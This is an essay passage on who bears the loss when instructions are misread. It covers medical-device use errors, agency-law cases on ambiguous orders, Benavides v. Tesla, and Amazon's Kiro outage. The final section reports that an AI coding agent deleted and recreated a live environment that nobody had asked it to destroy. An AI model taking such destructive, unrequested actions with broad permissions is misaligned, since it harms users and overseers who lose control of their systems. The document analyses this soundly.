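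Preventing harm and judging conduct are separate tasks. Classifying the missing decimal point as a use error means the maker should have planned for it. The hospital can still ask whether the nurse skipped a check that its rules required, and can retrain or discipline her if she did. Neither measure would fix the pump, and a conscientious nurse could make the same mistake at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

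The reply holds for most errors, but less clearly in borderline cases. Calling an act reckless is a judgment about conduct, so the test for abnormal use reintroduces blame. The maker usually classifies the act first, and it benefits from calling it abnormal use because it then has no design work to do. The main safeguard against abuse of the category is the requirement that design could not reasonably have controlled the act.

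### When the device interprets speech or predicts a dose

Fitts and Jones thought that in an ideal design "the pilot should decide what he wants, and when he wants it", and then make the simplest movement that would achieve it. A voice-controlled pump comes close to that ideal, but it can incorrectly infer what the user wants.

If a nurse asks for "fifteen millilitres an hour" and the pump registers fifty, she has done what the maker expected, so this is not a use error under the FDA's definition. The nearest precedent is the key bounce, which the FDA listed as a software defect. But a bouncing key is plainly broken, while a speech recogniser that gets one order in a thousand wrong may still meet its specification. The maker would do better to treat such recognition errors as a foreseeable hazard than to argue about whether they count as failures.

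If a screen also shows "50 ml/h" and asks the nurse to confirm, she might press yes without noticing the number. The event would then be a use error, because the maker expected her to read the number and the mishearing is no longer the only cause. In an argument about blame, the maker would point out that she approved the rate, but under the usability procedure the confirmation is another critical task to test, on a noisy ward with tired staff. Many of them may miss the wrong number, as most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command.

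A device that predicts a dose raises a harder problem, because the user may have no particular dose in mind. Someone with diabetes who relies on an automated insulin controller wants their blood sugar to stay in a safe range. A "different result" from the one expected therefore has to mean a different outcome for the patient rather than a different dose. If the user reports a meal they never eat and the controller gives too much insulin, that is a use error. If the user follows the instructions and the prediction is still wrong, there is no user action to classify as an error.

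The definition is weak here because it also covers a failure to act and depends on what the maker expected. A maker that expected users to check every predicted dose could call almost any bad prediction a use error, because the user failed to catch it. The test with representative users prevents this if the maker follows the procedure honestly. If those users don't check every dose, or can't tell a bad one from a good one, the design relies on checks that its users won't or can't make.

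The FDA has begun to include such devices in its examples without changing its basic approach. In May 2026 it issued final guidance on how much human factors evidence makers should submit. The new examples include an automated controller for type 1 diabetes, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*. At a briefing for manufacturers that July, recorded in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), Anthony Maiorana of the agency's human factors team declined to give a fixed definition of a complex interface, saying that artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what "complex" means.

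Two examples suggest how the FDA's guidance might treat a device that interprets requests. If a maker replaces an implanted pump's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen, the FDA expects a full report and a new validation test. If a maker improves the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions but leaves the interface alone, a short statement and summary are enough. The second requirement makes sense for human factors evidence, which is only one part of the FDA's review. It would be a poor fit for a speech-controlled pump, because a new model could change how the pump responds to the same words while every button and screen stayed the same. The 2016 guidance could address this problem, because it defines the user interface to include the logic by which the device operates. On that reading, a new speech model is a change to the interface, and the maker would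 have to reassess every critical task that begins with a spoken order.

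## Ambiguous orders to human agents: when the law expects a question

In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, called the principal. If the agent misreads an order, the principal cannot refuse the result for that reason alone. Courts consider whether the order could fairly be read the way the agent read it and, in more recent cases, whether the agent should have asked what it meant.

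### The sugar order

In the leading case, *Ireland v Livingston*, a Liverpool merchant named Livingston wrote to commission agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar. He set a maximum price covering cost, freight and insurance, and said that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents shipped about 400 tons in one vessel, and Livingston refused the sugar.

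Livingston said he had ordered a single cargo of 450 to 550 tons, so 400 was too little. The agents had understood 500 tons as a total, which they could buy and ship in parts as the market allowed. His remark about a suitable ship supports his reading, but he never wrote that all the sugar had to go in one ship.

The judges also found the letter hard to interpret. The Court of Queen's Bench decided for the agents, the Exchequer Chamber for Livingston, and the House of Lords for the agents again. Going by the names and dates in ICLR's *Ireland v Livingston*, the official report, the Lords brought in four other judges and took ten months to decide. On 30 April 1872 they held that Livingston had to bear the loss. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that a principal whose order has two meanings cannot disown an agent who honestly acted on one of them, because the misunderstanding is the principal's own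 fault for not writing clearly.

This result was sensible because Livingston could easily have added "in one ship" to his letter, while the agents would have had to write to Liverpool and wait weeks for an answer as the price of sugar moved. If they had lost, they would have been left with the 400 tons of sugar they had bought for him.

American courts adopted the rule. *Kinnear v. Powell* (Counsel Stack), a New York dispute over freight rates to Bombay and Calcutta, states the condition that the agent's reading must be "permissible" as well as honest. In the North Carolina case *Talge Mahogany v. Yeager* (case.law), a principal who had told an agent "to sit in and plug for us" at a meeting of creditors had to accept what the agent took that to mean.

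Two older English cases suggest where "permissible" ends. One agent was told to sell goods at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, net cash. He sold at 15 shillings and sixpence with two months' credit, and the court allowed it because the extra sixpence could cover the interest. Another agent had undertaken to sell stock when the price was 85 or over. The court held that he had to sell at 85 and could not wait for a higher price.

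### Asking by cable and by telex

By the First World War, merchants could get an answer from another continent in a day or two. Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, telegraphed his agent Gordon Bonas to get a seller in Ceylon to renew an expired offer of coconut oil. Bonas thought he was also supposed to accept the renewed offer, so he did. In 1921 the court held Weiss to the purchase (*Majeed v. Weiss et al*, New Law Reports). It applied the same rule as in the sugar case, although Bonas could have cabled to ask what Weiss meant.

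The court was also protecting the seller, who could not see what Weiss had told Bonas. Earlier in the same dispute, Weiss had cabled Bonas to "arrange fibre first", meaning a delayed shipment of coconut fibre, and Bonas promised the seller that Weiss would pay extra freight, which the seller put at £378. Chief Justice Bertram thought that an instruction to arrange the shipment covered any reasonable arrangement. Even if it did not, the seller had good reason to trust Bonas, because Weiss had referred to him in letters as "our Madras house". Lawyers call this ostensible or apparent authority, and it can bind a principal to an outsider even when the agent has gone beyond what the principal wanted.

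The English Court of Appeal limited the older rule in *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the second reported decision in that dispute. Indian buyers had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore. Punjab and Sind Bank had issued a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. European Asian Bank paid the sellers early, at a discount, expecting to collect the full sum later. According to Lloyd's Law Reports, the buyers then heard that the ship and cargo were lost and obtained an Indian court order stopping the payment.

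One question was whether the letter of credit had allowed European Asian Bank to pay the sellers at all. The bank argued that it could rely on its own reading of an ambiguous document. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that an agent who does so must have acted reasonably. He added that if the ambiguity is obvious from the document and there is time, the agent may well have to ask, especially with modern communications. European Asian Bank won because Punjab and Sind Bank had told it unequivocally that it would be paid, so Goff's remarks were not the basis of the decision, but they are now the usual qualification to *Ireland v Livingston*.

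His test is harder to apply when only one side can see the ambiguity. Livingston and his agents both knew what the letter said. But a user who types "delete the old backups" may have forgotten that there are also database snapshots and a folder called "site_old", and so see nothing unclear in the request. The AI agent has just listed all three, so it can see that "old backups" might cover more than the user had in mind.

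Goff's limit does not give agents a general duty to question their orders. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt held in the UK Supreme Court that a bank acting on a customer's clear instruction need not consider whether the payment is wise. Fraudsters had tricked Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 abroad, but nobody doubted what she had told the bank to do.

### Limits that nobody states

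Under American law, an agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) reprints the section that explains "reasonably". If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the word means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand by it in context. Suppose an employer tells an assistant to delete the backups. If she knows that her employer uses "backups" only for the nightly files, she has no authority to delete the snapshots, even if a stranger would naturally think the word included them.

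The section doesn't impose a separate duty to ask, but a reasonable person who sees two meanings in an order and can reach whoever gave it by phone will often call before doing something drastic.

An agent also has authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to the job. In Open Casebook's example, someone driving a package across the country for the principal may buy petrol but not a gaming system. Custom also limits how the agent may do the job. An English court decided in 1808 that a stockbroker told to sell shares could not sell them on credit, even if the client had not forbidden it, because brokers did not usually do that.

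An agent's small act can have legal effects beyond the agent's authority. In one Restatement illustration, a photographer lets her business manager endorse and deposit cheques. A magazine sends a cheque with a line on the back saying that endorsement releases all claims against the magazine. The manager understands that she may only deposit cheques, so under the Restatement's test she has no actual authority to give up the photographer's claims. An AI agent that ticks a box accepting new terms in order to finish a purchase raises the same problem.

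The Restatement requires agents to stay within their authority and follow lawful instructions. An agent who fails to do so may have to compensate the principal, and may also be liable to an outsider who relied on authority the agent lacked. Both remedies work only if the agent can be sued and can pay.

### What a question is worth

The change from letters to telexes can be put as a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has misread the order, *L* the loss that acting on the misreading would cause, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

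*p* × *L* > *c*.

This closely resembles the American judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. For the agents in Mauritius, *c* was weeks of delay while market prices moved, but for a bank in 1983 it was the price of a telex.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old backups". The agent could move the files to a bin that keeps them for thirty days, or it could destroy them. Asking a question would cost the user about $5 in time and interruption. These figures are invented.

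| | Move to a bin | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misreading | 20% | 1% |
| Loss if it is a misreading | $10 to restore the files | $50,000 |
| Expected loss from not asking | $2 | $500 |
| Cost of asking | $5 | $5 |
| Better choice | Go ahead | Ask |

The agent should go ahead in the case where it is much less sure of its reading. A question is worthwhile when the agent's doubt exceeds the inconvenience of asking divided by the loss from a wrong reading. That threshold is 50% for the bin and one in 10,000 for permanent deletion, so an agent that was 99.9% sure should still ask before deleting permanently.

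The calculation assumes that a user who is asked will always catch the misreading, but users often answer without reading the question. If the user catches a fraction *q* of misreadings, asking is worthwhile only when *q* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose a misreading would lose $1,000 (*L*), the chance of one is 2% (*p*), and asking costs $5 (*c*). The expected loss is $20, so the question is worth asking if the user reads it. If the user catches only 13.6% of misreadings, the share of Anthropic's testers who caught the dangerous command, the question saves an average of $2.72, which is less than it costs.

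Asking too many questions also makes later ones less useful. At the testers' rates of about 17% early in a session and 5% late, a question before the $50,000 deletion is worth $85 at first and $25 after fifty prompts. Fifty routine questions would therefore reduce the value of the important one by $60, on top of taking $250 of the user's time. A prompt to approve a command is admittedly easier to accept without thinking than a question such as "Should I delete the snapshots as well?", and even a reflexive "yes" to that question is an answer. Still, an agent that asks about everything protects its user less than the formula suggests.

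### The cheapest cost avoider

The formula determines when an agent should ask, but not who should pay if the agent doesn't. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law place the loss from an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if that party was not careless. This party is known as the cheapest cost avoider. The rule is meant to leave the decision about precautions to the person best able to make it, who will pay for prevention if it costs less than the expected losses and otherwise pay for the losses.

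This explains the sugar case and its later limit without appealing to honesty or fault. Livingston could have prevented the misunderstanding with three words. But a bank that can see two meanings in a document, and can get a reply the same afternoon, is usually better placed to prevent a misunderstanding than a drafter who noticed only one meaning.

Three parties can prevent the loss of the backups. The user can be more specific, and only the user knows that a snapshot labelled "test" contains last year's accounts. The agent can ask. The maker can build in a list to approve before deletion, or a bin for deleted files, once for all users. When the agent can see the ambiguity, the maker can usually prevent the loss most easily. It doesn't need to know what the files are worth, because it is clear from the command whether the deletion can be undone. When only the user knows the relevant facts,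 the user is better placed to prevent the loss, unless the maker could have done so with something as simple as a bin.

Under Calabresi's approach, if makers had to pay for every misreading, users would have less reason to write clearly, and makers would have good reason to build agents that ask constantly. Comparative fault reduces both problems by dividing the loss between user and maker, but a court then has to estimate what each precaution would have cost.

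### When the agent is software

AI agents seem to be the strongest case yet for expecting a question. An agent can write one with almost no effort, so the burden is mainly on the user's attention, plus a delay if the user is asleep. The agent can reduce the delay by doing the safe part of the job overnight and leaving the doubtful deletion until morning. Under Goff's standard, it would be very hard to defend an agent that destroyed the snapshots after recognizing that the order was ambiguous.

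A human agent who should have asked but didn't can lose the commission, the client and a lawsuit. An AI agent owes no legal duties and has no money, so the user's only realistic claim is against the company that supplied it. That company will usually say that it sold software and never agreed to act as anyone's agent.

For the same reason, makers should not be able to rely on *Ireland v Livingston*. The rule in that case protected agents who had spent money on the principal's instructions and owed him duties in return. A maker that told users to accept the results of their vague requests would be claiming an agent's protection without taking on an agent's duties.

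Legal scholars disagree about how much of agency law can be applied to AI agents. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses it mainly to identify what can go wrong. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, highlights his point that it is hard to determine what an AI agent knows or ought to know. That is a serious problem for the Restatement's test, which depends on what the agent had notice of. It may be less serious for misread requests, since a log can show that the agent listed three folders before it chose one. Kolt also doubts that AI agents can be controlled as human agents are, with pay, supervision and the threat of penalties, because software does not work for a commission and can act faster than anyone can supervise. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure instead.

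Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin are more willing to use existing law. In a 2024 essay they described AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and argued that courts should judge them by objective standards, such as reasonable care, which the people and companies who design, deploy and use the programs would have to meet. This removes one difficulty with the sugar case, because the court would not have to decide whether software had acted "honestly". It would ask whether the reading was reasonable and whether a reasonable agent would have checked. The court would still have to divide the loss between the user and the maker, since both are among the people responsible.

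*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects that a focus on principal and agent leaves out the third party, whose rights often depend on what they knew about the agent's authority. If an AI agent orders the wrong goods, the seller is in much the same position as the merchant in Ceylon. The user may have to pay the seller and then try to recover the money from the agent's maker. Banks have their own rules about authority for payments.

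Another proposal in the review, "Law-Following AI", would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Their makers would design them to refuse illegal actions, even ones the user orders. The proposal is aimed at agents that are too obedient, and it would do little for a user whose agent has lawfully deleted the wrong files.

The main objection to this comparison is that software is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent, and its official commentary says that a computer program is merely an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 against going further and making AI systems legal persons, partly because companies could use a system with no assets to shield themselves from liability. Treating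 the program as an instrument avoids that danger, but it makes the user the first to be held responsible when the program harms someone else. The user can still argue that the program was defective, and has a good argument if it permanently deleted files on an obviously ambiguous order when it could have asked.

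## Benavides v. Tesla: dividing fault between a driver and Autopilot

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had been reaching for his phone. He later testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. In 2025 a jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

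Autopilot had to interpret far less than an AI agent does. But the two sides disagreed about what pressing the accelerator signals to a partly automated car, and about how much the driver's trust in the car excused him.

### The crash

Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear. Autopilot had two parts, a cruise control that adjusted the car's speed to traffic and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The industry classes Autopilot as "Level 2", so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

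McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting. The cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62. The car kept steering, but the cruise control does not brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator. The dashboard showed a visual alert about this about a minute before the crash.

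Then McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was going 62 mph and was about 150 feet from the Tahoe. It displayed a visual alert but gave no cause. The collision pushed the Tahoe into the couple. McGee told the emergency operator that he "wasn't looking."

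Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the accelerator by up to 20%, and that McGee had not pressed it further than that. He was therefore using one part of Autopilot while overriding another. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the emergency braking.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) gave a second reason why the car did not brake. Tesla said that emergency braking in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. The car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not control anything. Tesla added that the plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, had never firmly said that the emergency brakes should have come on.

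### What the pedal meant

Tesla's lawyers argued that no existing car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" They said McGee, not Autopilot, was driving, because he had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator.

The plaintiffs relied on what McGee had believed about the car. He admitted knowing that the car could not drive itself, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that watching for them was his job. He also testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, because a driver could expect the car to miss the stop sign but brake for the Tahoe beyond it.

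A driver who presses the accelerator wants more speed, but he does not necessarily want to give up the car's braking. If McGee did not realise he had done so, his error resembles what Norman called a mode error, because the same light pressure on the pedal has different consequences when the cruise control is on. The dashboard alert is a fair answer to this, but a weak one if the driver has to rely on a single message for the next minute.

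The driver's belief does less to explain why he took his eyes off the road, since even a driver who trusts the emergency brakes shouldn't plan to use them. Tesla pointed out that he had driven this route dozens of times, and that on those trips the car had stopped at the stop sign only because he braked.

Under Calabresi's test, the loss falls on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, and who that is depends on how far back one looks. Both sides accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds, which seems to make the loss his. But before then, Tesla had three months of data on how he used Autopilot and years to decide where Autopilot would work.

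### The evidence against Tesla

Bloom dismissed two of the plaintiffs' four claims, for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, and left the jury to decide whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. According to Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, she wrote that McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible.

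Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. One resembles the Restatement's test of whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The other is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under both, the jury has to judge a 2019 car by what was technically possible when Tesla built it.

The plaintiffs first objected that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road at all. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal accident investigators had urged carmakers to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that more than 70 models left this choice to the driver. The one exception in 2019, a Cadillac, was built for hands-free driving. This comparison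 is good evidence of what consumers expected, but it doesn't show that a restriction was impractical. Tesla also argued that map-based limits did not suit a system that followed lane markings, yet the car already applied a lower speed limit on roads like this one.

The second complaint was that Tesla did too little to keep McGee's attention on the road. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", each of which locked him out of Autopilot for inattentive driving. He would often pull over and shift into park and back into drive so he could keep using Autopilot. On his last trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use.

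These strikeouts damage both sides' accounts, because McGee ignored repeated correction and Tesla could see that the correction was not working. Tesla answered that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the final 20 seconds, and that only four cars at the time monitored drivers with a camera. But McGee was looking at the floor during part of those 20 seconds, so the reading mostly shows how little Tesla could learn about a driver's attention from a steering-wheel sensor.

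Tesla had a stronger defense against the third complaint, the lack of braking. Its lawyers said that they challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped in those conditions, and that the plaintiffs never did. Programming cars to brake for objects outside the lane might also have made them brake for hazards that were not there.

Causation was a problem for the whole case. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, as other drivers had done at the same junction. They answered that Autopilot had made him complacent, which is plausible but hard to prove for an individual driver in a particular crash.

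The evidence that Tesla encouraged drivers in general to trust its cars too much is stronger than the evidence that it misled McGee. Tesla said in a video that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car's radar would detect anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and should keep the car from hitting it. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Nothing showed that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk, and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched other videos online, including one of people driving Teslas without their hands.

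Bloom thought that drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual they read on the car's touchscreen. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business groups in support of Tesla, objects that nobody needs a warning about speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone. That danger is obvious, but it is less obvious that a car will keep steering after a light touch on the accelerator has stopped its cruise control from braking.

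### The verdict in figures

The eight-person jury reached its verdict on 1 August 2025, after deliberating for less than a day, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. Expert Institute reports that the jury valued compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for a loss, at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo.

| | Parents | Angulo | Total |
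|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $59.00m | $70.00m | $129.00m |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.53m | $46.90m | $86.43m |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.47m | $23.10m | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.00m |
| Total against Tesla | | | $242.57m |

The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled (Fortune, 2025). He was not a defendant at the trial, so the verdict did not order him to pay the $86.43 million. The plaintiffs also could not collect it from Tesla, because Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong, but assigning part of the fault to McGee still reduced what Tesla owed for their injuries.

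The jury's fault percentages do not reduce punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla and its supporters say the cap should be calculated from Tesla's $42.57 million share of the compensatory damages, which would limit the punitive award to $127.71 million. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and leaves the $200 million punitive award intact.

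Tesla asked Judge Bloom for judgment in its favour or, failing that, a new trial or much lower damages. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where its supporters filed briefs in July 2026. Tesla relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding that Tesla was partly at fault.

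One argument for striking out the punitive damages, made by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), is that a court should not punish a manufacturer when someone else was primarily responsible for the injury. This would bring back the logic of user error, because the worse the driver behaved, the safer the maker would be from punishment, even if the maker had known for months how he was behaving.

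### What the percentages can and can't do

Comparative fault allowed the jury to hold McGee mainly responsible and still make Tesla pay $42.57 million in compensation. If it had been forced to choose between "user error" and "defective car", it would have had to ignore either the phone or the 23 strikeouts. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the company's "blame the driver" strategy may not hold up with juries. That goes a little far, since the jury did blame the driver as well as Tesla.

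Users who sue over their own losses may do worse. Since March 2023, Florida has generally barred people from recovering anything if they are more than half at fault for their own harm. If McGee had sued over his own injuries from a crash after that change, being 67% at fault would have left him with no compensation.

The method's weakness is that nobody knows how the jury arrived at 67 percent. The law supplied no formula, and the jurors did not have to explain their figure. They might have been comparing how much each side contributed to the crash, how badly each behaved, or how easily each could have prevented it. Any of these comparisons is awkward because McGee's share reflected his carelessness, while the plaintiffs could win on a defective design without proving that Tesla had been careless.

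Small differences in how a jury divides fault are expensive, because each percentage point moved $1.29 million of compensation. Tesla would have owed $32.25 million at 25% fault and $64.5 million at 50%. If Tesla is right about the cap, each point also moves the maximum punitive damages by $3.87 million. The percentage is also of little use to engineers, who can't tell from it whether a camera, a restriction on roads or a clearer alert would have lowered it. Still, an all-or-nothing verdict requires the same judgment and has larger consequences, because a slight change of mind could move the whole $129 million.

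### The British alternative

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, officials decide in advance when the person in the driving seat stops being the driver. They can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road. While an authorised system drives, the person in the seat (the "user-in-charge") cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. A company must answer to regulators for that driving. The user is still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts.

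Autopilot in 2019 would not have qualified, because McGee had to watch the road. He would have been an ordinary driver under the Act, with no immunity. The Act does, however, make it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when it lacks authorisation.

The immunity covers only criminal offences. Under a 2018 British law, when a car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims, who do not have to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

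At handover, the car issues a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control within a set period. During that period the car must keep driving itself, and it must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond, for instance by stopping. The user's immunity lasts until they take control or the period runs out, after which they have a driver's ordinary legal duties. Autopilot's visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash would fall far short of these requirements. But a user who has been reading also needs time to understand the traffic, and if regulators approve too short a period, that user will be legally responsible for driving on a road they have barely seen. Taking control early also makes the user legally responsible, so a user-in-charge who presses the accelerator to go a little faster could become the driver without meaning to.

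## Amazon's Kiro and other AI agents that deleted data

In Key Largo, Autopilot failed to brake. AI agents that delete data cause harm by acting, often in ways nobody asked for, which makes it harder to say that the user was in control. Amazon made a similar claim in February 2026, when it responded to press reports about an outage at its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), by calling the outage "user error, not AI error". Its engineers had been using Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and sells.

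### The Kiro outage

The main account is the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the cloud resources the system ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in mainland China.

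Nobody has published what the engineers asked Kiro to do. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper only that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". The wording of the request matters because the engineers chose the deletion if they asked for a rebuild, but not if they asked for a repair. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the action as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation, Amazon's service for building cloud systems from a written template. This is an ordinary way to clear a fault on a test system, but on a live system it makes the service unavailable to customers. If the engineers asked for a repair, Kiro may have inferred the goal correctly but missed a limit on how to reach it, one that any of them would have taken for granted.

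Three barriers could have stopped the deletion.

| Barrier | What happened in December |
|---|---|
| Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, by default | Unknown. Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked, or what the engineer saw |
| A second person approves the change, as was normal at AWS | The engineers did not require it, according to the Financial Times |
| The engineer's permissions limit what Kiro can do | They were "broader than expected", in substance, according to Amazon |

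The third barrier also applied to Kiro. Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions.

In its public reply, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and called the event extremely limited. It said the event had affected one service in one of 39 geographic regions and that no customer had asked about it. Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, thought that by counting regions, Amazon played down the loss of Cost Explorer throughout AWS's separate Chinese operation.

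The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper's sources described what the agent did, and Amazon explained why it was able to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The accounts directly contradict each other only about a second incident, which employees said involved an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

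Both the employees and Amazon had reasons to slant their accounts. Some of the employees doubted the tools, and they worked under a target that 80% of developers use AI for coding at least once a week. Amazon wants customers to buy Kiro.

Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards" but named only two: mandatory peer review for access to live systems and staff training. Peer review fits Amazon's diagnosis, since a second reviewer can stop a bad change whether a person or an AI tool proposed it. In March 2026 Amazon's retail business went further and moved to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). A rule specifically for AI-assisted changes is hard to reconcile with Amazon's earlier remark that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", although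 a different part of the business made the rule after different outages.

### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon mainly argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Much of this is right, because without the wide permissions the deletion would have failed no matter who attempted it. Limiting permissions also doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do, so permissions are usually the first thing to fix. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have had that much access to a live system without review, "AI or not".

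The argument shows that another tool could have deleted the environment, but the dispute is about how likely that was. The permissions allowed the deletion, but someone or something still had to choose it. An engineer using an ordinary command-line tool makes that choice by typing the command, while an engineer using an agent may have asked it only to fix a fault.

Put as arithmetic, the chance of a bad deletion is

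*a* × *d*,

where *a* is the chance that the permissions allow it and *d* is the chance that whoever is acting chooses it when they can. Suppose, with invented figures, that permissions are too wide in 2% of tasks, that engineers working by hand would wrongly delete a live system in one task out of 10,000 where they could, and that an agent would do so in one out of 1,000. In a million tasks, engineers would cause two such deletions and agents twenty. Cutting the share of over-wide permissions to 0.2% would bring the agents down to two. Amazon is therefore right that better access control would help a lot, and the access control could still be the same in both cases while the agent was ten times as dangerous.

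So the answer depends on whether *d* is higher for agents. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its defence relies on this claim, but it published no figures. Few outsiders could check it, since that requires counting the tasks that went smoothly as well as the failures.

An essay on longform.social objects that Amazon's clean separation between a permitted tool and a careless human suits passive tools, which wait for explicit instructions, and that Kiro is not one of them. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but permissions and choice are still separate problems, with different remedies and often different people in charge of them. An engineer can hold permissions that someone else set up, and if that happened here, "user error" blames the wrong person.

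Quinn thinks Amazon sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect a product. He writes that AWS posts a short notice after an ordinary outage, but published two rebuttals of the Financial Times within three weeks once the story involved AI. This pattern suggests he may be right about Amazon's motive, but Amazon's diagnosis could be correct even if its motive was bad. Quinn also admits that he has not used Kiro at scale.

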